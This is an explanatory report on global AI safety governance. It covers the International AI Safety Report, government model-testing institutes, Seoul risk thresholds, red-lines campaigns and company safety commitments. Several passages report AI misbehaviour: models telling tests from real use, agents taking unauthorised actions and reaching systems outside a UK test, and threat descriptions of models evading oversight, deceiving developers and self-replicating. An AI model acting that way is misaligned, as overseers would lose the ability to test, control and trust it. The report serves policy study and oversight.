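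No government can therefore block a finding, whereas any member of GPAI can block one of its reports. In return, governments do not have to agree with what the writers publish, and a government that nominates an adviser is supporting the process without endorsing the conclusions. The rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views.

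Britain still has a larger role in the report series than any other state. It commissioned the series and owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Bengio wrote in the first edition that the British government had agreed that the scientists would be completely independent.

### Three editions and their backers

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out before the Paris summit, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out before the New Delhi summit.

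| Edition | Contributing experts | Who nominated advisers | Governments that wrote forewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, including the United States and China; the EU and the UN | Britain, South Korea |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | The same 30 countries; the EU, the UN and the OECD | Britain, France |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, including China but not the United States; the EU, the UN and the OECD | Britain, India |

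The thirty countries were the 28 that had endorsed the Declaration at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Only the United States has dropped out. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still put the panel at 30 countries in November 2025, which suggests a late decision. When the final version of the report was published, Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to back it. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international agreements in general. The loss is mostly symbolic, since researchers at American universities and companies still wrote and reviewed much of the text, but the country where most leading developers are based no longer supports the one shared account of the risks that China does support.

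Keeping the report current has been a problem from the start. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. The team then began publishing shorter updates between editions. According to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), it issued two in 2025, and the second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

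### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues organise their findings around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its risks emerges. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI had advanced most in mathematics, coding and working unsupervised, but still failed at some simple tasks. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and agents can now complete far longer tasks.

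The evidence for harm varies from one risk to another. There is solid evidence that AI is used for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but no good figures on how common these are. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Governments had singled out the dangers of cyber and biological attacks at Bletchley, when they had much less evidence.

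The international scientific report judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It expressed more concern about testing, because models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. The report found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

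The International AI Safety Report recommends combining several imperfect safeguards to manage these risks, so that one may catch what another misses, and preparing society for the failures that get through. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary. The report also notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

### The report and the UN's scientific panel

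The United Nations now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in February 2026, according to the United Nations. The members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Like Bengio's writers, they summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy.

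The two projects also share people. The UN panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as its co-chairs. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the advisory panel for the first two editions of the Safety Report.

The UN denies that its panel duplicates existing work. It calls the panel the first global scientific body devoted entirely to AI and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That contrast is unconvincing for the Safety Report, which had already become a series. Bengio and colleagues addressed the duplication better by narrowing the 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's work. They dropped the 2025 sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. This moved the series back towards the narrow agenda that critics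 had attacked in 2023, but this time the UN panel had a mandate to cover the other topics.

The two reports still partly overlap. In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the UN panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had addressed the same issue five months earlier. The stronger argument for having both reports is that they reach different audiences. The UN panel's findings informed a meeting in Geneva that July to which the UN had convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most of those states were not represented at Bletchley and have never nominated anyone to the Safety Report's panel.

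Both bodies work much faster than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that this allows extensive review of drafts. The UN's AI panel has until 2027 to produce its first comprehensive report, and its preliminary report has already drawn criticism. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel's members relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and smoothed over their disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". The first edition of Bengio's report, by contrast, had a separate section for differing views.

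## Government testing of frontier models

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing evidence. On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller group of governments discussed producing their own evidence by testing the most advanced models. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU took part, along with leaders from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2024 the same ten countries and the EU endorsed a follow-up in Seoul, the Statement of Intent on AI safety science.

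### What governments and companies took on

The Bletchley text is only a chair's statement from the UK government, but it covers testing in more detail than the leaders' joint text from Seoul. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) is mostly about research and common methods.

The main idea at Bletchley was external evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests a model. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries.

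| | Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' part | See that outsiders test models developed at home; plan to build public testing capacity | Take steps towards compatible methods, which "may include" creating tests together |
| Companies' part | Devise and run their own safety tests; reduce the risks they find | None |
| Access before release | Tests "should" take place before and after deployment, but no company has to hand over a model | Not mentioned |
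| Sharing | Results go to countries where the model will be deployed, if sharing is safe and appropriate | Information about models' capabilities and risks, "as appropriate" |
| Who pays | Governments plan to invest, "depending on their circumstances" | Not mentioned |
| After a bad result | Nobody has to delay or withdraw the model | Not mentioned |

The most serious gap is that neither text requires anyone to act when a government tester finds a dangerous ability. The tester can tell the developer and perhaps a minister. The language on common standards is also weak. At Bletchley the governments said they "will plan to" work towards shared testing methods, which commits them to less than "plan to" would.

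The Bletchley statement gives the leading role in testing to the country where a model is developed. Other governments may see the results and remain free to protect their own citizens. Since most leading developers are American, this left the other participants heavily dependent on the United States, as Britain discovered in September 2026.

The leaders at Seoul declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This was a very weak commitment, but governments set up the network within six months.

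### Institutes without legal powers

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and asked it to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. The Biden administration founded an American institute the same year within NIST, the federal standards agency. By November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission each had an institute or an office with a similar role. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

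The American institute negotiated access with each company separately. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums that gave it access to new models before and after their public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements in May 2026, and by then the two older ones had been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The institute had by that time completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

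Britain also tests models developed abroad, which goes beyond the home-country role in the Bletchley statement. Its institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The names of those models are harder to find. An MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such matters.

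There is some evidence that the tests improve models. In 2025 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together and found security problems. Both companies then described fixes they had made as a result, according to NIST (2025). This is close to what the governments intended at Bletchley, although it depended on both companies being willing to cooperate.

Neither institute can compel a company to take part. The United States came closest to a legal duty in January 2024, when the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make developers report their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies only had to report on their own tests and did not have to give government testers access. Donald Trump rescinded the executive order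 behind the duty on his first day back in office.

Asked about compulsory testing in July 2025, a British minister said the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025). In August 2026, Narayan was still defending the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when testers identify harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Those powers would settle what happens after a bad test result, which the Bletchley summit left open. A right of access alone would not, because testers could examine a model but not stop its release.

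Testing itself carries risks. In late July 2026 the British institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on AI agents with reduced safeguards and recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the agents. According to eWeek, some agents reached real systems outside the test, though the institute identified no resulting harm.

### The international network

The ten institutes and offices launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and traced the project to the Seoul Statement of Intent. Kenya joined without having endorsed that statement, while Germany and Italy, which had endorsed it, took part only through the European Commission. China was not a member.

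The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the members' first trial, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from a text it had been given. In a larger exercise in 2025, members put over 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They checked whether the models would assist with crime or breach privacy or copyright, and whether users could get round their safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Grades given to the answers by an AI model did not always match those of human reviewers.

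A third exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Members mainly wanted to compare testing methods, so they did not try to rank the models.

These exercises addressed the problem that two institutes can reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they phrase questions or grade answers differently, which leaves neither government able to rely on the other's results. The first two exercises used models whose weights were already public, so no developer had to grant early access. They are evidence that institutes can work out common methods, but they provide little evidence about whether ten governments could examine an unreleased model together. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues urged the network to present its joint results in Paris and commit to more regular public reporting.

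The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the group's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The official reason was a new focus on the science of testing, but the joint exercises had always been largely about method, so the work probably changed less than the name did. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported that all ten members stayed, including the United States. The members later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

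### From safety to security

Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Participants at Bletchley had wanted tests to cover "significant societal harms" as well as national security, so this narrowed the scope of testing. The institute could still study risks other than misuse by criminals and hostile states. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that risks might also come "from the models themselves", and the tests of July 2026 recorded what agents did without permission.

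The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the staff tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers much as before, according to Tom's Hardware.

A year later, the White House (2026) made a larger change. Its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second testing process that covers only a model's cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The Congressional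 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a longer shift in focus from questions such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values to protection against attacks.

Much less of this work is public. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally, and some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's job to someone else. The administration completed the new framework in August but briefed only a handful of companies on it. Semafor reported in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that other companies might decline to take part because they knew too little about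 it.

Publishing a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers, but keeping cyber tests secret leaves outsiders unable to check the government's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. This would add a second opinion while preserving secrecy, but it would take longer.

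CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### Whether a government can insist

Testing before release is now common among the leading American developers but is not yet a general rule. By May 2026, five of the nine companies at the Bletchley session had announced agreements with the American institute: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Mistral had not, and neither had any Chinese developer. A company can also leave at any time, as the Congressional Research Service implies when it warns that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

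The EU has the clearest legal power to test models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. But developers can release a model without waiting for the Commission to test it.

The American order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, but the government can still restrict models through export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls after a security review with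 the company, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for that step is doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had told companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive. The threat may still work even if a court would eventually reject it, because a developer loses business from the first day. OpenAI limited a release that same month at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House says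 that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve releases, but it reportedly must approve the lists of partners who get early access.

Britain has no comparable power over these companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. According to Stan, a senior official explained, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The Bletchley statement gives the home government the main role, but its participants also hoped to work together on testing models before deployment, which the White House request made harder.

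The US administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers can again receive models early, as long as the companies agree and the US government does not change its position.

The administration's new AI task force also said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord, and that external safety auditors are to be hired by the end of the month. Private auditors would be compatible with the Bletchley statement, in which governments promised only to see that outsiders test the models. But if the companies choose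 and pay the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them that a government institute does not have.

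## The Seoul Ministerial Statement and the promise of shared risk thresholds

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they planned to work on deciding how much danger from an AI model is too much, a judgment that remains to be made even after testing shows what the model can do. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit. Only one of the two policy texts they endorsed in Seoul includes this plan.

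The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The text, which the Australian government reproduces, is mostly about general aims and has no mention of thresholds. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, backed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and called for cooperation to protect "democratic values".

The next day, ministers from those ten countries, the EU and 17 more countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, endorsed the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul, and China joined that day's discussion of safety, according to the UK government. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China "is not part of the agreements".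 The leaders' reference to democratic values would have been hard for China to accept, but the ministers' text has no such reference, so it is unclear why China did not endorse it either.

### What the ministers planned

In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and in identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Mitigations are safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who can use it.

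The next two paragraphs describe two kinds of severe risk. The first, in paragraph 1.3, is that a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second, in paragraph 1.4, is that a model could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. The ministers did not say that their list was complete. It omits cyberattacks, although governments had named cybersecurity as an area of special concern at Bletchley six months earlier.

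The promise is in paragraph W3, near the end of the statement. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

Governments could follow that wording without ever agreeing on shared thresholds, since they could fail to achieve the ambition, or consider a proposal and reject it. The ministers also did not assign anyone to draft the proposals or say what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

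Some accounts made the promise sound stronger than it was. The British press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the word "shared" does not appear in W3. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that the signatories would "set red lines", although the article added that the statement "lacked specificity". A red line usually means a ban that applies whatever safeguards are in place. The ministers meant something milder, since a developer could still release a model after reducing a risk that is severe only "without appropriate mitigations".

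### Why a threshold is hard to agree

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer has to do more to reduce the risk. A model might be able to guide someone with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus, but refuse when asked. Whether it has crossed a threshold depends on whether the threshold measures what the model can do or what it does when asked.

If the threshold is a capability, testers only have to establish that the model can give this help, but if it is a level of risk, someone must estimate how much more likely an attack becomes and how many people it might kill. Those estimates depend on how many people would try, whether they could get the equipment and what else might stop them. The same model could therefore be over the capability threshold and under the risk threshold.

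The model is dangerous without its refusals, though it may be safe with them until a user finds a way round them. The ministers defined their thresholds by the risk without safeguards, but in paragraph 1.2 they listed "implemented safeguards" among the criteria for assessing a model's risk. Two governments could therefore apply the same text to this model and reach different conclusions.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these limit risk directly, but harder to evaluate reliably. So they advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In their view, regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to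 define acceptable risk.

Other experts are less sure that governments should decide alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 specialists, mostly from the OECD's network, how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. The specialists disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43). They also leaned against governments setting them alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (+1.08). Such panels would be close to the collaboration the ministers had planned.

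| Type of threshold | What it measures | Where it is in use | Main difficulty | Support in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of computation used to train the model | The EU's AI Act, at 10²⁵ operations | A poor proxy for risk that can quickly become outdated | +0.28 |
| Capability | What the model can do, and which safeguards would then be adequate | Companies' safety frameworks | Tests are limited, and it is unclear which safeguards are adequate | +1.13 |
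| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Aviation and nuclear power | Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk from AI | +1.07 |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Proposals by scientists and campaigners | No definition is universally accepted | +1.01 |

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56). But they also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (+1.44), and their average answer was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release. Company employees were less supportive than other respondents of basing capability thresholds on an acceptable level of risk, and of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold.

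The survey is weak evidence of what 27 governments might accept. About three-fifths of respondents lived in the United States, Britain or France, and the questionnaire had no direct question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

### What was ready by Paris

The OECD did the most work on the question before the deadline. It opened a public consultation in July 2024, noting that "consensus is still developing" on how to determine thresholds, and received forty-five replies. The expert survey followed in the autumn, and the OECD's expert group on AI futures heard preliminary results (OECD, 2025). The full results, published in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, describe what experts think but propose no threshold.

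In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing institutes, also suggested measuring risks against "tolerance levels or thresholds" in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. The institutes did not name any, and they wrote that individual members "retain flexibility" in how they assess and weigh risks.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris summit, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour side event on thresholds at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside the city. It was the closest governments came to organising a follow-up to Seoul before the summit. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's own nuclear agency, and cites the Seoul ministers' ambition as part of the background. The account published afterwards, OECD's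 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the OECD or its members.

A consultation for the Paris summit, in which more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations took part, identified risk thresholds as a key concern, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank. Another think tank, CFG, urged the governments going to Paris to agree that international thresholds were needed, and to start with interim ones, described in words, that they could improve later. The leaders' joint text contains no thresholds. In March 2025, a month after the summit, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still called on the summit's participants and the institutes for a "concrete roadmap".

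No government appears to have explained publicly why the proposals never came. Participants in the Paris side event pointed to the difficulty of estimating the risks. American aviation regulators can require that the chance of a failure preventing safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour, because they know a great deal about how aircraft fail. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, so there are few past incidents from which to calculate a probability. Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also acknowledged that "how safe is safe enough?" is partly a question of values, which better measurements would not settle.

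A second explanation is political. CSIS describes the Paris summit as a shift from AI safety to AI adoption. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the French organisers for playing down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI and giving companies no slot to report on what they had promised in Seoul.

The political explanation is more convincing. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for not agreeing on a number, but governments could still have published a rough draft. The interim thresholds that CFG suggested did not need a number, and several companies wrote their own thresholds over the same period.

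### Thresholds in company and national rules

A more generous view is that the work promised in Seoul continued elsewhere. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to the OECD's account of the Paris discussion, developers' thresholds often cover similar subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and models acting autonomously. These include both of the severe risks the ministers named, as well as cyberattacks, which they left out. The EU has a threshold in law, and since June 2026 the American government has had one for cyber capabilities, a classified benchmark that the National Security Agency applies.

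The ministers can take credit for little of this, though. EU legislators had settled on their figure of 10²⁵ operations before the Seoul summit. That figure measures computation, which the experts in the OECD survey broadly agreed should not alone determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. Other governments cannot adopt the American benchmark as a common standard while it remains secret. The companies' thresholds are public, but each company writes its own, which is the arrangement the experts liked least.

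Britain, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, has no public threshold either. In January 2025 its government planned "new, binding requirements" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, building on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to UK Parliament (2025). A year later, an MP asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan replied that defining thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was a matter for the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, but did not say whether any of them had done so. In April 2026, Narayan told another MP that Britain prefers to regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", which would put most of the burden on whoever uses a model rather than on its developer.

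*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) traces the effort to set thresholds back to Seoul and describes their definitions as still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based." There are more thresholds now than in May 2024, but no common one. The Seoul promise is probably the most specific that governments have made at the summits, because it set out what they would produce and by when. It is also their clearest failure, though a government could argue that it did not break its word because it had only planned to collaborate.

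### The campaign for red lines

In March 2024, two months before Seoul, Western and Chinese researchers proposed something firmer, a list of things that no AI system should be able to do. As Schuett and colleagues summarise it, the list covers copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided, and deceiving its designers about any of these abilities. Commenting on the companies' Seoul commitments, Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing organisation METR, called international agreement on red lines "vital", according to Computer Weekly.

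The largest campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two civil society groups run it, the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign's own goal for that date is more modest, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to start them.

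The campaign offers examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular one, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easier to sign, but it postpones the problem that the Seoul ministers failed to solve. To ban models that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, someone still has to decide how much help counts.

Rules about how people use AI avoid much of that difficulty. The campaign's best example is the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. To accept that principle, neither government had to measure what a model can do.

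The campaign says it has talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up. These include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the safety of children. The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration contains none. With less than a month of 2026 left, neither the UN resolution nor the joint statement appears close.

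In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for internationally agreed red lines on AI, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump has been more willing to discuss guardrails directly with China.

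On 24 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods of evaluating risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wants countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The signatories of the Seoul statement, including the United States, had given themselves less than nine months for a narrower task.

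## The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The next day, ministers in Seoul said they planned to work on risk thresholds. Only companies signed the commitments, so they do not require any government to enforce them or act on what the companies publish.

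### From a menu to a promise

The model-testing organisation METR came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government recommended similar practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it called a "potential menu" from which a very small number of leading developers could choose. The Seoul pledge left less room for choice, because every signatory had to publish a framework by the same deadline.

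British officials already had reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Three of them had not yet done so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the science and technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international scientific report, welcomed the companies' pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

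Nine of the first sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Four more have joined since: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the main Paris summit, the British government added new names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

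Two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have never signed.

### What the companies promised

The pledge has three outcomes, under which companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be open about it (VII and VIII). The table is based on the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

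| Paragraph | What the company promises | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which tests to run, and how much weight to give outsiders' results |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them and give examples | Where the thresholds lie |
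| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards are good enough |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop altogether if safeguards cannot bring the risk down | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign responsibilities and sufficient resources, and keep its internal rules under review | Who has the final say |
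| VII | To report publicly on how it carries out the pledge, and share more in private with trusted bodies such as its home government | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its models and its framework | Whether to involve any outsiders |

OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, shows how paragraphs II to IV are supposed to work together. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give real help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI tests its models for this ability and must put strong safeguards in place before releasing one that has it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whether or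 not it plans to release the model.

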